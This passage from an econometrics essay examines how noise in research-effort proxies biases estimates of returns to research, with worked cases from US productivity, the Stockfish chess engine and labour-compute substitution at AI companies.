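The best-documented case of two trending series is US productivity from 1948 to 2014, using data that Erdil and colleagues took from Bloom and co-authors. The output A is total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined. To measure research effort, Bloom and co-authors divided national investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which they used as an estimate of researchers' wages. The 67 yearly readings give 66 usable intervals.

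Productivity fell in some years, so Erdil and colleagues could not run the log-linear regression. They used maximum likelihood instead, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, and applied it to a version of the Jones law with random shocks. This gave them the following estimates:

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Input elasticity λ | 1.33 | 0.82–0.87 |
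| Difficulty parameter β | 5.42 | 2.51–2.55 |
| Feedback parameter r | 0.245 | 17.4 |

The ranges come from two ways of calculating standard errors. The very large figure for r comes from bootstrapping, in which the analyst refits the model to many artificial data sets that imitate the sampling variation in the real one. Since r is a ratio, a few unusual fits can greatly inflate its standard error. When Erdil and colleagues kept only the runs with a positive λ, the median r was 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056. The data therefore determine r much more precisely than λ or β. But noise in effort distorts the estimates of both λ and β, so the estimate of r can be wrong even when its standard error is small.

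Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research effort influences productivity at all. A test that compares the fit with and without effort gives a p-value of 0.13, so if λ were zero, chance alone would produce an improvement at least this large about 13% of the time. In the bootstrap, 6 of the 100 runs produced a negative λ, which suggests a p-value of about 0.06. Neither figure meets the usual standard of 0.05. Erdil and colleagues think this strengthens earlier criticism of Bloom and co-authors' choice of input measure.

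Noise could have contributed to this result. In these data ρ is about 0.974, so ρ² is 0.949. The next table shows what different levels of reliability would imply. The formula for κ is exact for a linear regression but only a guide for a maximum likelihood fit. The typical errors assume that true effort grew by a steady 5.15% a year (own calculations).

| Reliability R | Typical error in a year's figure | κ | True λ implied by an estimate of 1.33 |
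|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | 0.81 | 1.7 |
| 0.98 | 14% | 0.61 | 2.2 |
| 0.97 | 17% | 0.42 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 22% | 0.03 | 52 |

A series that divides one rough estimate by another could plausibly have errors of 10% to 20%. Many of these errors are probably not random, though. Erdil and colleagues note that a college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015, which suggests gradual drift in the wage measure more than year-to-year noise.

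The last column is a reason not to apply the correction mechanically. Duplicated work should push λ below 1, and a meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. An implied λ of 2 or 3 is therefore hard to believe, and one of 52 is not credible. When κ is close to zero, dividing by it mostly magnifies chance variation in the estimate.

### Noise or collinearity

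Collinearity could also explain the weak result, even without measurement error. When two explanatory variables rise and fall together, it is hard to separate their effects in a regression. The standard errors become large, but the estimates are still right on average.

Erdil and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of each estimate by 1/(1 − ρ²). With a ρ of 0.974, this factor is 19.5, so the standard errors are 4.4 times as large as they would be if effort and productivity were uncorrelated. Without collinearity, the standard error of λ would be about 0.19 instead of 0.82, and an estimate of 1.33 would be seven standard errors from zero instead of 1.6 (own calculation). Collinearity alone can therefore explain why the test fails to reject λ = 0.

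Noise alone could also make the estimate statistically insignificant. It reduces the slope by the factor κ, but it also adds variation to the proxy, which lowers the standard error somewhat. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error therefore falls to at most √κ times what it would be without noise. If the reliability is 0.98, perfect data on effort would typically have raised that ratio from 1.6 to at least 2.1, just past the usual significance threshold of about 2 (own calculation).

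The two problems probably occur together, since the correlation that inflates the standard errors also lowers κ. Suppose the true λ is 1 and κ is 0.61. The estimates would then centre on 0.61, and the actual estimate of 1.33 would be less than one standard error above that. But 1.33 is also less than one standard error from 1, where the estimates would centre if there were no noise, so the fit is consistent with either case.

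Doubling the number of observations, with the same correlation and level of noise, would cut the standard error of λ from 0.82 to about 0.58 but would not change κ.

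## What the bias does to the feedback parameter

Random error in measured effort shrinks the estimated input elasticity λ by the factor κ, the conditional reliability of the proxy. The same error also biases the estimate of β, so the estimate of r, which is λ/β, can come out too low, too high or correct. If the estimate of β were right, r would shrink along with λ, and estimates of r would be conservative. Chan and colleagues also write that imperfect proxies could bias r in either direction. They have badly drawn field boundaries in mind, but random error alone can have this effect.

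### How noise in effort biases the difficulty parameter

In most historical data, effort was high when software efficiency was high. Let δ be the slope from a regression of log effort on log efficiency, so that 1% higher efficiency goes with δ% more effort. A regression of the log rate of progress on log efficiency alone then has a slope of −β + λδ. When efficiency is 1% higher, progress is β% slower because ideas are harder to find, but the δ% of extra effort makes it λδ% faster. Noise in the proxy cannot affect this slope because the regression does not include the proxy.

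Adding the proxy to the regression splits this total between two coefficients without changing it, which is an exact property of least squares. Write λ_est and β_est for the values that the regression finds on average. The noise is unrelated to efficiency, so the proxy rises with efficiency at the same rate δ as true effort does. This means that

−β_est + λ_est δ = −β + λδ

Since λ_est is κλ, it follows that

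β_est = β − λδ(1 − κ)

If effort and efficiency have risen together, δ is positive and β_est is too small. The noisy proxy captures only part of the effect of effort. Because efficiency is correlated with effort, the coefficient on efficiency includes the rest, which makes the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find look smaller than it is.

In the invented field from the first section, λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and r = 1.6. If δ is 0.4 and κ is 0.6, the regression gives a λ of 0.48 and a β of 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.37. These estimates are 40% and 26% too low, respectively, so the estimate of r is 1.29, which is 19% too low.

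### True r as a weighted average

Dividing β_est by λ_est and rearranging gives the true r (own derivation):

1/r = κ(1/r_est) + (1 − κ)δ

The inverse of r is a weighted average of δ and the inverse of the regression estimate. In the example, 1/r = 0.6/1.29 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.625, so r is 1.6.

The number 1/δ is close to the growth-rate ratio, g_A/g_I. If both series grow exponentially, log effort rises by g_I a year and log efficiency by g_A, so δ is g_I/g_A. Since κ lies between 0 and 1, the true r must lie between the regression estimate and 1/δ, or roughly between the estimate and the growth-rate ratio.

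An analyst can calculate both ends of this range without knowing how noisy the proxy is. Noise does not bias δ, because the proxy is the dependent variable in the regression that estimates δ. The range still depends on the classical assumptions, and both ends have sampling error. Reversing the main regression can narrow the range further.

### Steady, slowing and accelerating progress

Noise reduces λ by the share 1 − κ and β by the share (1 − κ)rδ. β therefore shrinks by a larger share than λ when rδ is above 1, meaning the true r is above the growth-rate ratio, and by a smaller share when rδ is below 1. As the first section showed, the ratio equals r when progress is steady, is above r when progress slows down while effort grows, and is below r when progress speeds up.

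The table applies this to the invented field, with a true r of 1.6, a κ of 0.6 and an estimated λ of 0.48 throughout (own calculations).

| Rate of progress | δ | 1/δ | Estimated β | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.625 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Slowing | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 1.29 |
| Speeding up | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 2.67 |

When progress is steady, λ and β shrink by the same proportion, so r is right on average. But if both series grow almost exponentially, κ is close to zero and the analyst divides one very small number by another, so the ratio can vary widely from sample to sample.

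When progress is speeding up, noise makes the estimate of r too high. Severe noise can turn the estimate of β negative, as if ideas were getting easier to find. With a κ of 0.3 in the last row, β_est would be −0.06 and r_est would be −8 × 0.5 = −4. The weighted average still holds for the inverses, but in this case it shows only that r is above 1/δ, with no upper limit.

Ho and Whitfill suggest in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that algorithmic progress may have accelerated with the rise of reasoning models. If so, an analyst who regressed recent progress in language models on a noisy measure of effort would probably overstate r, and therefore the chance of runaway progress.

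The US productivity data are close to the steady case. The regression-like fit by Erdil and colleagues gave an r of 0.245, and the growth-rate ratio is 0.27. If the errors in measured effort are random, the true r lies between these two values. A reliability of 0.98 implies a κ of 0.61, and correcting for it raises λ from 1.33 to 2.2 and β from 5.42 to 8.5, but r only from 0.245 to 0.256 (own calculation). So the noise makes the estimate of λ almost useless but hardly affects r. A wrong trend in measured effort, however, would shift both ends of the range.

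### The Stockfish study

For the chess program Stockfish, the regression estimate and the growth-rate ratio are far apart and on opposite sides of 1. Stockfish is the only software project for which Erdil and colleagues had frequent measurements of both efficiency and effort.

Its developers publish the gain in playing strength from successive versions in Elo points, the standard rating scale in chess. They also publish how much strength the program gains from running faster, which Erdil and colleagues used to convert strength into efficiency. A gain of ΔE points multiplies A by exp(ΔE/143), so a gain of about 99 points doubles A. This gave them 255 readings of A. Their proxy for effort was the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the main platform on which developers try out proposed changes.

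In 2020 the developers added a small neural network that evaluates positions, and efficiency jumped. A jump that large would be extremely unlikely under a normal distribution, so Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law by maximum likelihood with heavy-tailed shocks, which allow for rare, very large gains. They calculated standard errors by bootstrapping the fit 100 times.

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
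|---|---|---|
| Input elasticity λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| Difficulty parameter β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| Feedback parameter r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The standard errors are much smaller than for US productivity because tests and efficiency are much less correlated. The hypothesis that effort has no effect has a p-value of 0.004. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, with and without an effect of effort, and compared how well the two versions predicted the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times as probable under the version with effort (own calculation from their log-likelihoods). They split the data at 80% so that the first part included the 2020 jump. With an earlier split, the comparison would have depended mostly on which version happened to allow for large jumps.

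Epoch AI calls its Stockfish estimate of r weak evidence against runaway progress, if AI research resembles work on chess engines. Its other software estimates all have medians above 1, but it gives Stockfish more weight because the data are better. Davidson and Houlden (2025) write that their forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and the Forethought report on returns to research both draw heavily on Epoch AI's estimates.

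### Correcting the Stockfish estimate for noise

The count of completed tests is probably accurate, but it is a noisy measure of effort. A developer who submits ten versions of a small adjustment adds ten tests, while one who works for a month on a new idea may add only one. The daily count also depends on how many computers are connected to the platform.

The growth-rate ratio of 2.4 implies that δ is about 1/2.4 = 0.42. The next table applies the weighted average for several values of κ. Its second column gives the standard deviation of the error as a percentage of the standard deviation of the true variation in effort that does not move with efficiency (own calculations).

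| κ | Relative size of error | True λ | True β | True r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| 0.73 | 61% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.78 | 0.64 | 1.23 |

The estimate reaches the threshold at a κ of 0.73. An ordinary proxy could have a κ this low. If efficiency accounted for half the variance in log tests, a κ of 0.73 would correspond to a reliability of about 0.87, meaning that about 13% of the variance was noise. An estimate of 0.82 is therefore poor evidence that r is below 1 unless the number of tests tracks effort closely.

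The correction does not establish that r is above 1. If κ and δ are treated as known, the standard error of the corrected r is about 0.16 at a κ of 0.8 and 0.17 at a κ of 0.5 (own calculation). Even the corrected value of 1.23 is less than 1.5 standard errors above 1.

The corrected figures are also approximate, because the formula comes from least squares and Erdil and colleagues used a different method. In their model, more effort increases both the average gain in efficiency and the spread of the gains, so the estimate of λ draws on both. Because the model's shocks are heavy-tailed, unusual observations such as the 2020 jump also have less influence than they would in least squares. Erdil and colleagues report that a seemingly small change in how the shocks depend on effort substantially changes λ, β and r. A researcher could test the approximation by adding artificial noise of known size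 to the test counts, refitting the model and measuring how far r moves.

The value of δ is approximate too. The ratio of average growth rates equals 1/δ only if both series are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, and neither the test counts nor an efficiency series with a sudden jump is straight. But the result is not very sensitive to δ: r would reach 1 at a κ of 0.77 if δ were 0.3, and at a κ of 0.65 if δ were 0.6 (own calculation).

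Effort may also respond to progress. If developers run more tests when the work looks promising, effort is correlated with the error term, and neither the original estimate nor the corrected one is reliable. Erdil and colleagues say this could make effort look more or less important than it is, and could overturn their finding that effort matters at all.

### Assuming a value for the input elasticity

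An analyst who is willing to assume a value for λ can avoid attenuation. With λ set to 1, the effort term moves to the left-hand side of the regression:

ln g − ln X = constant − β ln A + (u − v)

The noise v is now in the dependent variable, where it makes the estimate of β less precise but does not bias it. The estimate of r is then 1/β. Bloom and co-authors set λ to 1 in their study of US productivity and found a β of about 3.1, which implies an r of 0.32.

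They compared progress per unit of effort in an early and a late period instead of running this regression. They then divided the fall in the logarithm of progress per unit of effort by the rise in the logarithm of efficiency. Averaging over periods of about a decade removes much of the yearly noise. Erdil and colleagues advise against this shortcut because it treats growth over a whole period as if it were growth at one moment, though they estimate that the resulting error in β is only a few percent in this case. They recommend the exact solution of the Jones law instead, which also requires a known λ.

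The assumed value of λ can make a large difference. If the analyst assumes 1 and the true value is λ, the regression gives on average (own derivation)

1/r_est = λ(1/r) + (1 − λ)δ

This is another weighted average with δ. If the true λ is below 1, assuming 1 pulls the estimate of r towards the growth-rate ratio. If the Stockfish fit is right and λ is 0.392, an analyst who assumed a λ of 1 would get an r of 1.37 instead of 0.82 (own calculation).

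Assuming a value for λ is equivalent to assuming a value for κ, because the regression estimates their product, κλ. For Stockfish, assuming that the true λ is 0.78 implies that κ is 0.5, and either assumption gives an r of 1.23. Stockfish's r exceeds 1 if and only if the true λ exceeds 0.54.

The range also narrows if duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. In that case, κ is at least 0.39 and r is at most 1.37, well below the growth-rate ratio of 2.4 (own calculation).

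But there is little direct evidence on λ for AI. Ho and Whitfill point out that earlier estimates of λ above 1 are unrealistic, since they imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. They attribute these estimates to a lack of data, and hope that r can still be estimated reasonably well when λ and β cannot. In the computer vision estimates of Erdil and colleagues, for example, λ has a median of 1.41 and a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.02, far wider than the interval for r.

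### Using cumulative effort

Forethought's definition of r, which uses cumulative effort, suggests a different regression. If λ is 1, adding up progress over time turns the Jones law into

A^β = A₀^β + βθC

where A₀ is efficiency at the start and C is the total effort since then. Once A^β is much larger than its starting value, the first term on the right hardly matters. Taking logarithms then gives

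ln A ≈ constant + (1/β) ln C

When λ equals 1, the slope 1/β equals r, so an analyst can estimate r directly by regressing log efficiency on log cumulative effort.

The noisy variable is now the only explanatory variable, so noise multiplies the estimate of r itself by the reliability of log cumulative effort. The bias is always towards zero, whether progress is slowing down or speeding up. But it is usually small, because errors in different years partly cancel when the analyst adds up effort across years.

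Suppose that effort has long grown by 0.23 log points a year and that each year's count has an independent error of 20%. The error in the cumulative total is about 7%. Over ten years, the reliability of log cumulative effort is about 0.99, compared with 0.92 for log effort in single years, so the estimate of r is about 1% too low (own calculation). If effort instead triples every year, the latest year makes up two thirds of the total, so the error in the total is 14%. But the trend in effort is then so steep that the reliability is even closer to 1.

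Missing early data are a more serious problem. Cumulative effort should include work done before the records begin, but the amount is often unknown. If the analyst starts the count at zero, cumulative effort doubles very quickly in the first few years while efficiency rises much less, so the estimate of r is too low. The starting term A₀^β can also remain important for years. With the Stockfish estimate of β and growth of 55% a year, A^β rises only about eightfold in a decade (own calculation).

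A close fit is not much reassurance either. Cumulative effort can only rise, and efficiency usually rises too, so the two would be highly correlated even if effort did not affect progress.

### Dividing the growth rates

The growth-rate ratio escapes attenuation, but it differs from r when growth is unsteady, as it probably is for Stockfish.

Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio works well even without steady growth if effort rises continuously and λ is large. The most recent and highest levels of effort then dominate the sum of I^λ over the period, so efficiency follows current effort closely. When λ is small, earlier effort still makes up much of the sum, and efficiency takes longer to settle into a steady relation with effort. The estimated λ of 0.39 for Stockfish is small, which helps explain why its growth-rate ratio is almost three times the fitted r.

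For AI, the two growth rates are the main source of error. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in software efficiency as low as 1.5-fold, for the initial training of small models. If effort triples each year, that implies an r of 0.37, compared with the 2.1 that follows from their highest estimate (own calculation). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, argues that some earlier analyses used overly conservative estimates of software progress. Correcting them raises r in direct proportion. But some software improvements only help with more training compute, which could hold progress back when hardware stops growing, so the net effect on the case for runaway progress is unclear.

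The growth of effort is also becoming harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. They leave this out of their calculation because they lack spending shares and their figure for software progress dates from 2024. If such work made up 5% of research spending and grew at that pace for a year while the other inputs tripled, effort would grow by 1.50 log points instead of 1.10, and the growth-rate ratio would fall from 1 to 0.73 (own calculation). Growth would also no longer be steady, so the ratio would be a poor guide to r.

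Another way to measure the growth of effort is to subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, because compute prices fall quickly and wages do not. If an index understates price growth by 0.1 log points a year, estimated effort growth will be too high by the same amount. If effort actually grows by 1.10 log points a year, the estimate of r would then be about 8% too low (own calculation).

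The table compares these methods with the Bayesian estimates from the second section.

| Method | Effect of random noise in effort on r | Main other source of error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate λ and β together | Too low if progress has slowed, too high if it has sped up, right on average if it was steady | Too little separate variation in effort | Stockfish, 0.82 |
| Assume λ and estimate β | No bias, but less precision | A wrong value of λ | US productivity with λ = 1, 0.32 |
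| Regress efficiency on cumulative effort | Too low, usually by a small amount | Missing data on early effort | Forethought's definition of r |
| Divide the growth rates | No attenuation; small errors either way | A wrong trend in either series, or unsteady growth | Stockfish, 2.4 |
| Bayesian estimate from one growth figure | Small, because errors in single years largely cancel | The prior and a wrong trend | Computer vision, 1.44 |

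## Why yearly changes and comparisons within laboratories suffer more

The regressions so far have used the level of effort in each year. Analysts with data on several laboratories usually use changes from one year to the next instead, or each year's distance from the laboratory's own average. Both methods remove differences that could distort the estimate of λ, but they also discard much of the true variation in effort while keeping the noise.

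### Fixed differences between laboratories

Suppose that one laboratory has 2,000 researchers and excellent internal tools, while another has 500 researchers and poor tools. If the first makes faster progress, a regression that compares the two attributes the effect of the tools to headcount. The analyst can prevent this by giving each laboratory its own constant a:

ln g = a + λ ln I + u

This constant, which economists call a fixed effect, covers everything about a laboratory that stays the same over time. Subtracting either the previous year's equation or the laboratory's average over all years cancels it. Using yearly changes also removes the shared upward trend that can make unrelated series look connected.

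In *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* (1986), Griliches and Hausman pointed out that this remedy, removing fixed effects, worsens the bias from noise. Ignoring fixed effects usually makes a slope too high, while noise makes it too low, and removing the fixed effects lowers it further. In their sample of 1,242 US manufacturing firms from 1972 to 1977, the variance of log output was 2.27 across all firms and years, but only 0.031 when they measured each firm against its own average, so almost 99% of the variation was between firms. Independent yearly noise keeps five sixths of its variance after subtracting a six-year average.

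### Changes over one year and over several

Write σ² for the variance of the noise v in log headcount, and suppose that the noise is independent from year to year. A change over j years contains the noise of two years, the first and the last, so its noise has a variance of 2σ² whatever the value of j. The usual attenuation formula then gives

slope = λ(1 − 2σ²/V_j)

where V_j is the variance of the j-year change in ln X. True effort usually moves further in five years than in one, so V_j grows with j and the bias shrinks.

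In an invented example, true yearly growth in effort has a standard deviation of 0.2 around a common average, and log headcount measures effort with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1. Both growth and error are independent across years. The variance of a true one-year change is 0.04, and the noise adds 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so the estimated slope is 0.04/0.06, or 67%, of λ. Over five years the true variance rises to 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 while the noise is still 0.02, so the slope is 0.20/0.22, or 91%, of λ (own calculations).

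| Comparison | True variance | Noise variance | Share of λ in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year changes | 0.04 | 0.02 | 67% |
| Two-year changes | 0.08 | 0.02 | 80% |
| Five-year changes | 0.20 | 0.02 | 91% |
| Nine-year changes | 0.36 | 0.02 | 95% |
| Distance from a ten-year average | 0.066 | 0.009 | 88% |

Griliches and Hausman show that whenever true effort is less correlated between years that are further apart, estimates from one-year changes are the most biased and those from the longest possible changes are the least. Estimates from deviations from each laboratory's average fall in between. Longer changes don't reduce the bias if effort only fluctuates around a fixed level, because it then moves no further in five years than in one.

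Measuring changes over longer periods also leaves fewer observations. Ten years of annual figures give nine one-year changes per laboratory but only one nine-year change, so four laboratories would provide only four observations of nine-year changes.

### Recovering the elasticity from two estimates

The bias depends on j in a known way, so an analyst can use two estimates to remove it. Noise adds 2σ² to the variance of both the one-year and the five-year changes and nothing to their covariances with progress. Subtracting one from the other therefore cancels the noise:

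λ = (C_5 − C_1) ÷ (V_5 − V_1)

C_j is the covariance between the j-year changes in ln g and ln X. In the example, if λ is 0.8, C_1 is 0.032 and C_5 is 0.16, so the one-year slope is 0.53 and the five-year slope is 0.73. The formula gives 0.128/0.16 = 0.8, the true value of λ. The analyst can then solve the bias formula for the error variance, which is 0.01 (own calculation).

Griliches and Hausman studied how employment responds to output. In theory, 1% more output should raise employment by at least 1%. They found a slope of 0.48 with one-year changes, 0.64 with deviations from each firm's average and 0.73 with five-year changes. Applying the formula to the one-year and five-year slopes gives 0.79 (own calculation). Output was probably recorded accurately, but firms hire for the output they expect, so unexpected demand acts like noise. Griliches and Hausman estimate that this noise made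 up less than 0.3% of the total variance of log output but close to half the variance of its yearly changes.

*The Importance of Measurement Error in the Cost of Capital* (Goolsbee, 2000) applied the method to taxes on 22 types of equipment between 1963 and 1988. With one-year changes, a 10% tax credit for investment appeared to raise equipment prices by 0.6%. With two-, three- and four-year changes, the figure rose to 2.6%, 3.8% and 4.3%. The six possible pairs of estimates implied similar error variances, averaging 19% of the variance of the tax measure. This agreement is better evidence of noise than the rise in the estimates alone. Coefficients on economic output and interest rates did not rise steadily with longer changes, so Goolsbee concluded that those variables contained little noise.

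The subtraction works only under several assumptions:

- The noise has the same variance every year and is independent from year to year.
- True effort in each year is unrelated to the disturbances in every year.
- Effort has the same effect over one year as over five. If new researchers need two years to become productive, the slope rises with the length of the change even without noise.
- There are many laboratories. The formulas describe what happens as the number of units grows, and with four laboratories chance could easily account for the gap between two slopes.

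The third assumption often fails in research on how easily firms replace labour with capital. Chirinko, Fazzari and Meyer (2004), in *That Elusive Elasticity*, compared averages over two seven-year periods for 1,860 firms and estimated a substitution elasticity of 0.40. Their earlier study of the same data used annual investment and found 0.25. They attribute the gap partly to firms responding less to temporary changes than to permanent ones. According to Chirinko and Mallick (2017), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, methods that leave temporary variation in the data underestimate this elasticity by 40% to 70%.

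### Errors that last longer than a year

Errors in research data often persist. A database that misses a company's London office one year will probably miss it the next year too. Biørn (2009), in *Measurement Errors in Dynamic Panel Data Analysis*, expects cyclical errors in stocks that statisticians build up from yearly flows. In flows such as sales or investment, recording a transaction in the wrong period often makes errors in neighbouring periods negatively correlated.

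If errors j years apart have a correlation of q_j, the noise in a j-year change has a variance of 2σ²(1 − q_j), compared with 2σ² for independent errors. Positive correlation makes short changes less noisy, because part of the error cancels. Suppose the correlation in the example is 0.5 for neighbouring years and halves with each further year. One-year changes then give 80% of λ, compared with 67% for independent errors, while five-year changes still give 91%. An analyst who wrongly assumed independent errors and combined the two estimates would get 94% of λ, and would estimate the error's standard deviation at about 0.06 instead of 0.1 (own calculations).

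If measurement errors are negatively correlated across years, short changes are even noisier than the basic formula implies. Griliches and Hausman show that when errors persist for only a year, one-year changes can be better than long ones. Tests on their own data rejected both independent errors and constant error variance.

### Lagged values as instruments

Measurements from other years can also serve as instruments, variables that are related to true effort but not to the noise. For the change in headcount from year 2 to year 3, the levels in years 1 and 4 qualify if errors are independent across years. The levels in years 2 and 3 do not, because they share noise with the change. Using year 4, the estimate is

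λ = Cov(change in ln g, ln X in year 4) ÷ Cov(change in ln X, ln X in year 4)

and the noise drops out of both covariances.

Persistent errors leave fewer valid instruments. If errors in neighbouring years are correlated, the instrument must come from a year at least two years away from both ends of the change. With four years of data, no year meets this condition for the change from year 2 to year 3. Biørn shows that when errors persist long enough, there may be no valid instruments.

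An instrument must also predict the change in true effort. In the invented example, growth is independent of everything before it, so the level in year 1 does not predict the change between years 2 and 3. The level in year 4 does, because it includes that growth. But a laboratory that makes a breakthrough in year 3 may attract money and hire more people in year 4, which would make headcount in year 4 related to the disturbance.

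Weak instruments can produce absurd results. When Griliches and Hausman allowed for errors correlated over one year, they estimated a slope of −41.8 for the change from 1972 to 1976, with a standard error of 1,573. Goolsbee, by contrast, used instruments at most five years old and estimated that the tax credit raised prices by 5.5%. Using only levels from four and five years earlier gave a similar estimate, so there was no sign of persistent errors.

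Meijer, Spierdijk and Wansbeek (2015), in *Consistent Estimation of Linear Panel Data Models with Measurement Error*, object that assumptions about how the errors correlate over time may be hard to justify, because nobody observes the errors. They construct instruments from other features of the data, such as a skewed distribution of true effort. These methods also rely on large numbers of units.

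### Labour and compute at four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu used comparisons within companies to estimate how easily labour can replace research compute, with 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the substitution elasticity ε, the percentage by which a company raises compute per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When ε equals 1, effort has the form L^s E^(1−s).

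Whitfill and Wu assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs for the research they want to do. An extra dollar must then add the same amount of effort whether it goes to staff or to compute, which implies

ln(E/L) = constant + ε ln(W/P)

Here E is research compute, L is headcount, W is the average wage and P is the price of a unit of compute. Each company has its own constant, which also absorbs any error that stays the same over time.

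A second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Each such experiment takes more compute as models grow. The replacement adds the logarithm of training compute to the right-hand side of the equation. The table gives estimates of ε, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | Compute and labour | Frontier experiments and labour |
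|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The first version makes labour and compute strong substitutes. In the second, the estimate of ε is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the model does not allow negative values, so labour and compute are close to perfect complements. Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute should not change the estimate.

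They describe their results as qualitatively similar across all these checks. However, the first version's estimate falls below 1, to 0.89, when compute prices are calculated differently.

Their main caveat about compute is that they assume a fixed ratio of research to training compute. If the true ratio changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because it treats the number of frontier experiments as constant. They consider the wage data reliable only where financial statements exist, and elsewhere they assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. For compute prices, they used rental rates and partly guessed which chips each company used. They also warn that prices may respond to companies' choices and that four companies are a small sample.

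### Which way noise moves the substitution elasticity

The first version has research compute on the left-hand side and the ratio of wages to compute prices on the right. Random errors in research compute therefore make the estimate of ε less precise without shrinking it, but errors in wages or compute prices shrink it toward zero. If 20% of the remaining variance in the price ratio were noise, an estimate of 2.58 would imply a true value of 3.2 (own calculation).

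Errors in headcount work differently where Whitfill and Wu calculated wages by dividing staff spending by headcount. An overcount then lowers both compute per worker and the measured wage by the same percentage. This creates points along a line with a slope of 1, so the estimate becomes (own derivation)

κε + (1 − κ)

where κ is the conditional reliability of the price ratio. The noise pulls ε toward 1 instead of zero. With a κ of 0.8, an estimate of 2.58 would imply a true value of 3.0. Either kind of noise therefore makes labour and compute look less substitutable than they are, and cannot explain why the first estimate is so far above 1.

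In the second version, training compute is on both sides of the equation, because research compute is a fixed fraction of it. An error in training compute moves both sides together. The regression then gives too much weight to training compute and too little to the price ratio. Let τ be the percentage by which training compute rose for each 1% rise in the price ratio, and κ_T the conditional reliability of training compute. If the second version is right and the other variables are accurate, the estimate is (own derivation)

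ε[1 − (1 − κ_T)τ]

This can be negative even when ε is positive. For instance, a true ε of 0.5, a τ of 4.2 and a κ_T of 0.71 would produce both headline estimates, 2.58 in the first version and −0.10 in the second. A κ_T that low is plausible, since Whitfill and Wu reused the previous year's figure when a company released no major model. So the second estimate is weak evidence against moderate substitution.

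The same noise could make the second estimate differ from the first even if the first version were correct, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. With a τ of 4.2, κ_T would have to be about 0.36 to lower the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10 (own calculation).

### What substitution means for combined effort

Combining staff and compute into one measure of effort requires a value for ε. When the inputs are good substitutes, effort grows almost as fast as the faster-growing input, but when they are complements, the slower-growing input limits its growth. The table applies three values of ε to Ho and Whitfill's growth figures for OpenAI, starting from their compute share of 0.67 (own calculations). The last column covers full automation with fixed compute, using Whitfill and Wu's conditions for explosive growth.

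| ε between staff and compute | Growth of effort | Growth-rate ratio | r needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.19 | 0.93 | Above 1 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.96 | Above 3 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 1.29 | No value is enough while β is positive |

If noise makes ε too low, effort appears to grow too slowly and the estimate of r is too high. The estimated threshold is also too high and changes much more than r does, so an analyst who looked only at r could draw the wrong conclusion about runaway progress. Tadepalli cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that compute limits research, but leaves the compute used for research out of the model.

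The problem is more severe when frontier experiments are the second input. The number of such experiments is constant in Whitfill and Wu's data, so an ε of zero would mean that combined effort did not grow between 2014 and 2024. Software still progressed over that period, so the growth-rate ratio would be infinite. It seems more likely that ε is above zero or that the number of experiments did grow.

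Whitfill and Wu also plan to estimate λ and the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Measured effort would then become an explanatory variable, and comparisons within companies would magnify its noise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and compute. The company would know these amounts exactly, so recording errors would not shrink the estimates. Such experiments are expensive, but using AI labour instead of human labour would make them cheaper. The cheapest option Cunningham and colleagues list is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

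## Errors that are not random noise

Attenuation is guaranteed only when the error in a proxy is unrelated to true effort, to software efficiency and to the disturbance. Each condition can fail in data on AI research. A proxy may respond too strongly to effort, drift away from it as software improves, or rise because research happened to go well. Hausman notes that estimates are still often too low in such cases, but they can also be too high. Several of these errors also distort growth-rate ratios, which random noise hardly affects.

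### Wrong scale

Suppose a proxy contains no noise at all but responds to effort on the wrong scale, so that ln X = k ln I. Replacing ln I in the log-linear regression with (ln X)/k gives

ln g = constant − β ln A + (λ/k) ln X + u

The regression estimates β correctly but gives λ/k instead of λ, so it estimates r as r/k. The growth-rate ratio has the same bias because the proxy grows k times as fast as effort.

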